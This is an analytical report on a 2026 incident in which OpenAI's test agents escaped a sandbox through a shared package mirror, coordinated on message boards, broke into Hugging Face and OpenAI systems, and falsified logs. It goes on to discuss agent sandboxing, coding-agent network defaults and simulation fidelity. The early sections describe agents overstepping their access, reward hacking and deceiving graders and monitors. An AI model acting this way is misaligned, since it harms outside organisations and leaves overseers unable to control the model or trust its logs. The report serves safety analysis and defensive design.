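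Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

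OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, twelve days after its agents got back online, and only because agents had also broken into its own systems. An alert on 19 July led staff to that intrusion, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents used a recently published Linux flaw in this second intrusion, so OpenAI's systems had a known weakness as well as unknown ones.

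Although hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and security staff see many harmless alerts, the responders in June described the activity correctly at the time. The on-call staff judged it tolerable. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which examines models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but somebody would still have had to decide to stop the run in July.

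### What the outside investigators found

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who examined the agents' behavior, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main July message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

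About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting what they already had. Even an engineer who knew the scoring program line by line would not have foreseen the attack, because the agents were acting on a false belief about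 the program.

Working together also let agents do things that one agent could not. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, such as by trying to crash their own target to see what would replace it. One agent, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents fully from one another, so nobody had planned for a group that could divide up the work.

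Some agents also learned to falsify their logs. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which an agent made the log show one command while it ran another. These attempts were small and obvious. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless the two describe different logs. Reconstructing a run afterwards requires logs kept where the agent cannot alter them.

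### Tasks with no solution

The main July message board began when an agent with no legitimate way to succeed posted a request for ideas. It had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the hidden text. Its situation was typical. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

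Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, or about 270 to 360 tasks. That is more than the 198 that no model has solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have solved some supposedly impossible tasks in ways the creators did not intend.

The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, to measure the most they could do. Its summary of the incident refers to "difficult tasks without a safe exit", since agents earned nothing for honestly reporting that a task was impossible.

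Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the mirror as both a message board and a route to the internet. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, OpenAI found a sharp rise in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. OpenAI deleted the old messages when it wiped the mirror in July, but the model kept what it had learned from using them. A leak in a training environment can therefore affect a model's behaviour long after engineers have closed it.

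Removing broken tasks would reduce the pressure, but a test of a model's limits has to include tasks at the edge of its ability. Builders often cannot tell in advance which of those tasks are impossible, so they should design the barrier for an agent that has run out of permitted options and still has days to work.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how the account read.

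The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings but admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions.

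A bigger problem is that most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that they lied, but could not rule it out. The findings about the size of the board and the existence of the collaboration are fairly secure, since the messages survive and the investigators traced a sample of them to individual transcripts. The conclusions about motives depend more on which passages the analysis agents chose.

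### A boundary that includes every reachable service

The agents' environment included every service they could reach from their containers and, as Lampson's rule of transitivity implies, whatever those services could contact in turn. In the invoice job, if the internal package store fetches updates from a public registry, the finance manager's list has to include the store, the registry and anything else the store can contact.

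A shared service also connects agents that run at different times. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the mirror, and used them to regain administrator control.

Security engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. He points out that browser makers assume their sandboxes will eventually fail, so they limit the damage in advance. OpenAI instead blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents.

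Horatau is more convincing about the design, because similar things had happened in May and June. But the agents' abilities mattered too. Agents got through the mirror within about a day of the restart, even though engineers had just rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. The design might have lasted for years against an occasional human intruder, but it faced thousands of persistent agents.

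### What would show that the new environments hold

OpenAI's redesign addresses this failure, but a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that the redesign works. Agents reached the internet through the old mirror for about six weeks before OpenAI took it offline, and outsiders heard nothing about the access at the time.

Deliberate attacks are better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI reported using its strongest models to attack its new environments on a large scale. These agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to learn this from its own test than from Hugging Face, but the results mean that single layers of the new design could still fail. Its safety therefore depends on whether agents can get through all the layers in one attempt.

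The absence of escapes in testing is strong evidence of security only after many attempts. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would produce about 60 escapes in an evaluation with 20,000 agents. To be confident of fewer than one escape on average in that evaluation, testers would need about 60,000 attempts without a success. If agents share their discoveries, their attempts are not independent, so the number needed is harder to calculate and probably higher.

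The attempts would also have to resemble the conditions of July, with impossible tasks, budgets of several days and many agents running at once. A short test with a single agent would have missed most of what went wrong. Testers could start the attackers with full control of a sandbox or a shared service. If the agents then got no further, that would be direct evidence that the next layer works without the one before it.

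Some of the evidence has to be about how staff respond to alerts. In June the monitoring tool worked, but staff let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Unannounced drills could test whether staff do this when it means interrupting an expensive run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, developers put such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI regards those industries' rigour as something to aim for, because new levels of capability bring complexity that is hard to anticipate. A safety case would at least give the person who approves a run something definite to examine. It would be more persuasive if outsiders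 could test the barriers, which the METR and Redwood Research investigators had no mandate to do.

OpenAI no longer treats containment as sufficient. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents sandboxing as one layer alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous use. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

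Evidence that the walls hold will also go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Walls that held against July's models may not hold against Astra, so testers have to repeat their attacks with each new model. They can only partly do this for training environments, because the model the walls must contain does not exist until training is under way. Until then, engineers can test the walls only with weaker models.

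## How much real work fits inside a sealed environment

Even an unbreakable sandbox is of little use if people can't get their work done in it. Whether they can depends on what each job needs from outside while the agent is working. A simple test is whether the job could be done if someone carried a memory stick into a locked room, left the agent to work there alone, and later carried the result out.

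### What different jobs need from outside

A charity that wants a two-page summary of its sixty-page annual report can put everything the agent needs on a memory stick. The report contains all the facts, and the summary affects nobody until the charity sends it to donors.

Work that depends on changing records can fit in a sandbox as long as the records change slowly compared with the time the agent takes. For example, a school can copy its lists of teachers, rooms and classes on Monday and have an agent plan next term's timetable from the copy. The copy will usually be good enough, though someone will have to adjust the plan if a teacher resigns on Tuesday.

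An agent looking for a hotel room for tonight needs current prices and vacancies, because a copy of hotel websites saved this morning could send the guest to a full hotel. But the agent only has to read, so engineers can give it access to the live sites without any means of booking or paying.

Cancelling a phone contract requires an effect outside the sealed environment. An agent can write the cancellation letter inside it, but the contract continues until the phone company receives the letter and acts on it.

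Many jobs combine these needs. In the invoice job, the agent can match two hundred invoices to purchase orders using a copy of the accounts. But it needs fresh information to check whether a supplier has just changed its bank details, and it can't settle a dispute without the supplier's agreement. Nearly all of the job's steps might fit in a sandbox even though the whole job does not.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives some idea of how many professions include self-contained work. It covers 44 occupations, from compliance officers to film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a written request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The benchmark leaves out manual work and tasks that require personal data, proprietary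 software or talking to other people.

GDPval's tasks were chosen to suit this format, so the benchmark can't show what share of a compliance officer's week would fit in a sandbox. The scores on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* don't measure that share either. They are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Under the usual Elo formula, that 266-point difference means judges would prefer Opus's work to Flash's about 82% of the time.

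### Working on a copy and accepting the result

Work done in a sealed environment becomes useful when someone accepts it. The agent changes only a copy, then hands back a finished document or a list of differences from the original. A person or an automatic check decides whether to change the original.

An agent's effects are much easier to foresee when it works on a copy inside a sandbox. The person who starts the agent doesn't have to predict what it will produce, because she can inspect the result before it affects anything outside the sandbox. She only has to foresee what could happen while the agent is working, and if the sandbox holds, the worst outcome is wasted time and a ruined copy.

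Since long before AI agents existed, programmers have kept a project's code in a repository, a store of files with a record of every change, so anyone can propose a change and others can examine or undo it. Coding agents fit easily into this arrangement. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on the user's computer or in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the cloud version, the setup stage has network access but the agent then works offline by default.

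Suppose an online bookshop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer uses a voucher. A programmer at the shop gives the problem to such an agent:

1. A setup program copies the shop's repository into a new container and downloads the packages that the code needs.
2. The service removes any passwords and keys that the setup used, and disconnects the container from the internet.
3. The agent finds the code that calculates delivery charges and writes a test that places an order with a voucher. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
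4. The agent corrects the code and runs all the shop's tests in the container, with a small practice database in place of the real one.
5. It returns a diff, which lists the lines it removed and added, with a short explanation.
6. The shop's own server runs the tests again on a clean copy, and the programmer reads the diff. She either merges the change into the shop's code or discards it.

No customer's order changes before the merge. If a colleague has edited the same lines in the meantime, the programmer has to reconcile the two versions.

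OpenAI recommends that users work with proposed changes, called patches, instead of letting Codex edit their main files directly, and that they review its work as they would a colleague's. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code has some of these precautions built in. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, each session gets a new virtual machine with a copy of the repository. The user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the machine, and the agent can upload changes only to the session's own working branch, a separate line of development that others can review.

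Companies already use agents this way on a large scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, then give engineers the finished changes to review. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and return their changes by morning. Both companies use an automated reviewer to check the agents' actions, but Anthropic does not say how far they also seal the environment. These examples are evidence that accepting finished changes from agents works in practice, but they don't show that all this work could be done offline.

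### What the person who accepts has to catch

Once the bookshop merges the change, the new code runs on real orders and can access real customers' data. The sandbox protected outsiders while the agent was working, but now their protection depends on how good the review was. Passing tests are only partial evidence, because the agent may have weakened a test to make it pass, so a careful reviewer looks first at any tests the diff changes.

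Human reviewers cannot easily keep up with agents that write code all day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) warns that the volume of code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly, and proposes automated review. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the rate was about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

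Anthropic tested how people judge single commands in the middle of a job, which is different from judging a finished change. Other Anthropic figures suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. Part of that gap must have another cause, since most commands are harmless and people can reject a plan for reasons other than danger. But the gap gives some support to asking people to review the result once instead of approving many separate steps.

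Accepting an agent's work saves the most effort when checking it is much quicker than doing it. A program can check in a second whether the school's timetable ever puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but not whether the staff will tolerate the timetable. The charity's summary takes longer to check, because someone has to compare its claims with the sixty pages it summarizes. If a mistake would be serious, the charity may save little effort by using the agent.

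### What coding agents can reach by default

Copying and accepting works best for coding, but the makers of coding agents disagree about how much internet access coding requires. The table shows their default settings, mostly as they documented them between April and August 2026.

| Coding agent | Where it runs | Network access by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | User's computer | None |
| Codex | OpenAI's cloud | Available during setup, then none |
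| Claude Code | User's computer | With the optional sandbox on, new sites need the user's approval |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's cloud | Listed sites only, such as package registries and GitHub |
| Copilot | GitHub's cloud | Listed sites, mainly for downloading packages |
| Cursor | User's computer | None for commands in the sandbox |
| Cursor | Cursor's cloud | Any site |
| Zed | User's computer | None |

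Most of these agents start without network access on the user's own computer. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company's agent can run sandboxed commands without asking because they have no network access. The code editor Zed lets its agent request more access if the agent gives a reason. Claude Code, by contrast, doesn't use a sandbox unless the user turns it on. Anthropic notes that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A programmer who misses the warning may wrongly believe the sandbox is running.

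Defaults are generally more open in the cloud, probably because the agent works on a disposable machine that doesn't contain the user's other files and often has to download packages. Cursor has the most open defaults, which let its cloud agents contact any site and run every command without approval. Cursor acknowledges in *Security & Network* that an attacker could therefore trick an agent into uploading the user's code. Users can restrict their agents to listed sites, and company administrators on the enterprise plan can enforce that choice.

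Closed defaults also have exceptions. Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its command line, so setup steps and separate tool servers can still contact other sites. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may also get past the firewall. In Claude Code's cloud version, connectors to services such as a company's document store run through Anthropic's servers and aren't subject to the user's list of permitted sites.

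When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed change that gives the blocked address and the command that tried to contact it. If the reviewer decides the agent needed that site, they can add it to the firewall's list of allowed sites.

Some jobs that seem to need fresh information need only a saved copy of the web. By default, Codex's search tool uses an index of web pages that OpenAI has already collected instead of fetching live pages. This is enough to answer a programmer's question about how a function works, since the answer rarely changes from week to week, but not to find a hotel room for tonight. OpenAI uses the same restriction in-house, and *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that its own staff's agents may contact expected sites freely but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

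### How often agents need to leave the sandbox

The most direct figures on how much coding work fits inside a sandbox come from inside OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed within a sandbox that had no network access and 720 had to leave it. Many actions that leave the sandbox are routine, such as simple network requests.

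If a person had to approve each exit, 720 of the 10,000 actions would have interrupted someone. OpenAI had a separate agent review the requests, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and had to stop and ask the user in the other three. OpenAI reports that, across its use of Codex, stops for human approval are about 200 times less frequent than with manual review.

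This isn't directly comparable with the 84% fall in permission requests after Claude Code introduced its sandbox. That sandbox let the agent take actions that could do little harm without asking. OpenAI's reviewer instead let agents leave the sandbox without a person's approval, which saves more time but makes their surroundings somewhat less foreseeable. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed almost 10% of simulated cases in which an agent overstepped the user's request.

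People can also abandon a sandbox that is too restrictive. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given it standing permission to run any command beginning with "python". A Python program can do almost anything a user can, so this permission nearly cancels the sandbox. Anthropic found that a quarter of its users' interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Supporters of sealing by default therefore have a practical reason to include commonly needed packages and documents in the sandbox, since each missing one gives users another reason to switch it off.

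### What usage data show about outside effects

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of individual actions by agents in general, examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, although Anthropic treats this as an upper estimate. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

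The share of agents' work that could take place in a sealed environment may be much lower than the 99.2% of tool calls that are reversible. If every job took 125 tool calls, the last of them an irreversible payment, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but none of the jobs would fit. Reversible actions can also need the outside world, as when an agent reads a live web page or creates a calendar entry that it could later delete.

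The figures have other limits. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see whether the actions were real. It doesn't know, for example, whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were tests. It also sampled single calls, so jobs with many small steps, such as coding, count for more than jobs with few.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. He divided them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use.

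This increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents are rapidly moving out of the sandbox, because an action tool may only edit a file, which an agent can do in a copy. Stein also estimated use from downloads and did not see whether agents called the tools. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and these tools can work on copied websites as well as live ones. The fast growth he found in tools for financial transactions is the clearest sign of growing demand for effects outside the sandbox, because a payment achieves its purpose only when real money moves.

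None of these studies gives the share of agents' jobs that would fit in a sealed environment. To estimate it, researchers would need a sample of whole jobs and a judgement about what each one required from outside. Anthropic can't yet produce such a sample from its public interface because it can't reliably link requests from the same job. Based on the available figures, most steps in coding work probably fit, but the share of complete jobs is unknown, especially in fields such as sales and customer service.

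### Two jobs that did not fit their sandbox

A job that could fit inside a sealed environment may still fail there because its builders left out something it needs. One example is the spreadsheet exercise that led an OpenAI agent to attack the package mirror in May 2026. If the builders had copied the linked Google Drive files into the sandbox, the job would have needed nothing from outside.

On 12 May, an agent left a note on the mirror requesting a protein database file. The next day, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file and could read web pages through OpenAI's WebCache. It searched for the file's name, its digital fingerprint, the protein sequence and related source code, and found nothing. It then guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked for the file there, using login details that somebody had exposed online. Web access gave the agent more places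 to look and more ways to do harm, but did not supply the file.

OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it also says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the number of tasks make it hard to guarantee that an agent can solve each one as intended. Some faults arise within the environment itself. In one task on a copy of a social media site, the agent had to change a post's update time to a particular value, but the site had no function for doing so. The agent took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it.

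A program could catch some of these faults before a run by listing every link and file name in a task and checking that each one exists inside the sandbox. It would probably have found the Google Drive links, but not the missing function on the social media site. To find that, someone would have to complete the task, or have a trusted agent attempt it under supervision.

In ordinary use, an agent that lacks something can often ask for it. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own were to request missing credentials or access. The user can then supply the file, open a connection or drop the job, but an agent in an unattended run has nobody to ask.

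## Whether results in simulation carry over to real use

People who release an agent from its sandbox usually rely on how it performed there. If the invoice agent settles 180 of 200 disputes with simulated suppliers, the finance manager will expect it to settle about 90% of the real ones. Whether she is right depends on the simulation's fidelity, or how closely it matches the real setting in the respects that affect the result. Researchers can measure fidelity by giving the same agent the same tasks in both settings. They have done this for customers and websites, and more loosely for a small business.

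### Simulated customers and real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* describes an experiment in which 451 people and 31 AI models played the customer in the same 165 tau-bench tasks, all with the same agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and succeeded in 77.8% of its conversations with the easiest one. An operator who used that model to simulate customers would expect the agent to fail in about 22% of conversations, but it would fail in about 36% of those with real people.

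The likely reason is that simulated customers are easier to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. People were more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake, while some models politely tried another approach. In the invoice job, a simulated supplier would probably quote the invoice number, but a real one may write "still waiting for our money" and leave the agent to work out which of three invoices the supplier means.

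More capable models were not reliably better stand-ins for people, and better instructions may not be enough either. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Separate groups of people score 92.7 on that scale when compared with each other. The trial was small, with 50 tasks, so it shows that the problem is difficult but doesn't show that it is unsolvable.

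Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, researchers ran each of tau-bench's shop tasks five times with a simulated customer and GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from zero to five out of five, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

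Those averages are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 31% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39% of the Americans. Some of the first gap is probably chance, since an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance explains the second gap less well.

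The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Testing with a single simulated customer doesn't show these differences. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of simulator. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score on the full set of shop tasks from 67% to 76%.

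People and the scoring program often disagreed about which conversations were successful. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures in the larger experiment, people judged 71% to be successes. They judged a third of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can't see the database, so some of them may have believed that an agent had changed an order correctly when it had not. But the program can also mark a valid solution as wrong because it differs from the answer key.

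The people in both studies were also role-playing. They had no parcel to return and no money at stake, so real customers may differ from simulated ones by more than these studies found.

### Copied websites and live ones

Some of the best-known figures on web agents compare easy and hard tasks on live sites, so they don't show whether results from simulated sites carry over to real ones. In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue and colleagues ran six agents on their own set of 300 live tasks and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in 56%, and the other four in about 30% each.

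To find out why WebVoyager was so much easier than their own tasks, Xue and colleagues built a very simple agent that made one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of theirs. WebVoyager's automatic judge was also lenient, partly because it counted tasks as solved when agents wrongly reported success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested 22 combinations of model and harness on Xue and colleagues' tasks, and the best scored 42.3%.

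*Emergence WebVoyager* kept the live sites but tightened the rules. It named the site on which the agent had to finish each task, replaced expired dates and removed questions that a model could answer from memory. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% overall, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported, and its scores on individual sites ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's. Tests on live sites can therefore also overestimate an agent if the tasks are easy or the marking is generous.

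*WebHarbor* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It presents copies of 153 websites and reports four agents' scores on both WebVoyager's live sites and copies of those sites.

| Agent's model | Live sites | Copied sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

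All four agents scored higher on the copies than on the live sites, but their ranking stayed the same. Two unrelated rankings of four agents would match completely only once in 24 times, so this is moderate evidence that copies can show which agent is better. They are less useful for measuring how much better. GPT-5.1 trailed the larger Qwen model by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 on the copies, so no fixed reduction would convert scores on the copies into live scores.

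The researchers attribute the higher scores to the absence of outdated content and access restrictions. They found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date, and that bot detection blocked about 38% of Xue and colleagues' tasks. An outdated task is a fault in the test, so a copy that fixes it gives a more accurate score. But a site that blocks automated visitors will also block a customer's agent, so a copy without bot detection overstates how much the agent can do.

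Skills that agents learn on copied sites do seem to carry over. The *WebHarbor* researchers trained a small model entirely on copies of websites, leaving out all 15 of WebVoyager's sites. Its score on the live versions of those 15 sites rose from 60.2% to 81.2%, and its score on Xue and colleagues' tasks rose from 47.0% to 70.4%. Another team had trained the same starting model on live sites, and it scored 74.1% and 67.0% on the same two tests. That team's figures come from its earlier paper, so the two models may not have faced identical pages, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a large model. Still, the result counts against the claim that agents can learn to handle the real web only by using it.

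### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can stay coherent over a long job by having it run a simulated vending machine business. Each step is simple, but agents often got worse as the job went on. Andon Labs, which built the test, then worked with Anthropic to see how this would carry over to the physical world. In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack.

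The shop was partly simulated. The agent's email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. But the goods, money and customers were real, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free items. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

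By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, but no meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. Customers usually tried to trick each installation's agents several times a day. One agent ran a promotion that sold $50 of store credit for $1, and it agreed when a customer asked to buy $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It cancelled the promotion's orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

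The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, used newer models and better tools. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them, which was among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare. Customers kept finding new approaches, however:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree, until another employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
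- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole department had voted his way. The agent ended up announcing that a colleague had been elected chief executive.
- When somebody reported shoplifting, the agent offered that person a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harsher. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it draws on lessons from real use. Epoch's list contains nothing like the onion contract or the false vote. Builders could add both now, but they know of them only because real people tried them.

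This comparison is much looser than the ones with customers and websites. Nobody ran the same model in both shops at the same time under the same conditions, and there was no human shopkeeper for comparison. Most of the customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed testing the agent, which Andon Labs accepts may have made the trial less realistic. People in an ordinary office might test the agent less. The evidence is therefore good for learning what can happen in a real shop, but not for estimating how often it would happen.

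One weakness found in simulation also appeared in real use. Agents handled small tasks well but struggled to plan over a long period with both the simulated and the real machines.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which three models ran competing simulated vending machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Without records from a real shop run by the same model on similar terms, these results are weak evidence of what a model would earn in real use or how it would treat competitors.

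*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its café in Stockholm, where the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. The manager then suggested a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode in it. A simulated café would reveal this mistake only if its builders had thought to model the kitchen equipment.

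### Tests that leave out the product's safeguards

Results from even a perfect simulation can mislead if the agent tested differs from the one people will use. An agent's results depend on its harness and instructions as well as its model. *WebHarbor* tested GPT-5.5 on 306 tasks with two harnesses. The model solved 27% with a harness that worked through the screen and 80% with OpenCode, a harness for coding agents that had been given the same kind of tools. The older GPT-4.1 solved 26% with the first harness and 1% with OpenCode.

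Tests of a model's maximum ability deliberately use a different configuration from the one in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its products have. In its later experiments, the production harness and instructions could reduce models' attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, compared with the lighter prompts it uses for research models.

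The result can be seen as reassuring about products, because someone who knew only about the July tests would greatly overestimate how often a customer's agent would attack other systems. The product's other safeguards should lower the risk further. OpenAI found that its classifiers would have flagged the hacking tasks and the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

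The same result implies that an agent could make a hundred times as many attacks without the production harness and instructions. Developers remove them in their own research, and a customer who builds a different harness around the same model may not use them. Good conduct in the product is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in any other configuration. A test in the production configuration also can't show what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards, so it can't replace a test of the model's maximum ability.

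OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives the reduction without the underlying rates. If half of all runs had compromised infrastructure before, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 200, or about 100 agents in an evaluation with 20,000. If one run in 100 had, it would leave about two agents. OpenAI's report also names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, so it isn't clear which product the figure describes. Because the harness and the instructions changed together, readers can't tell from the figure how much each contributed.

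### Fidelity for a particular question

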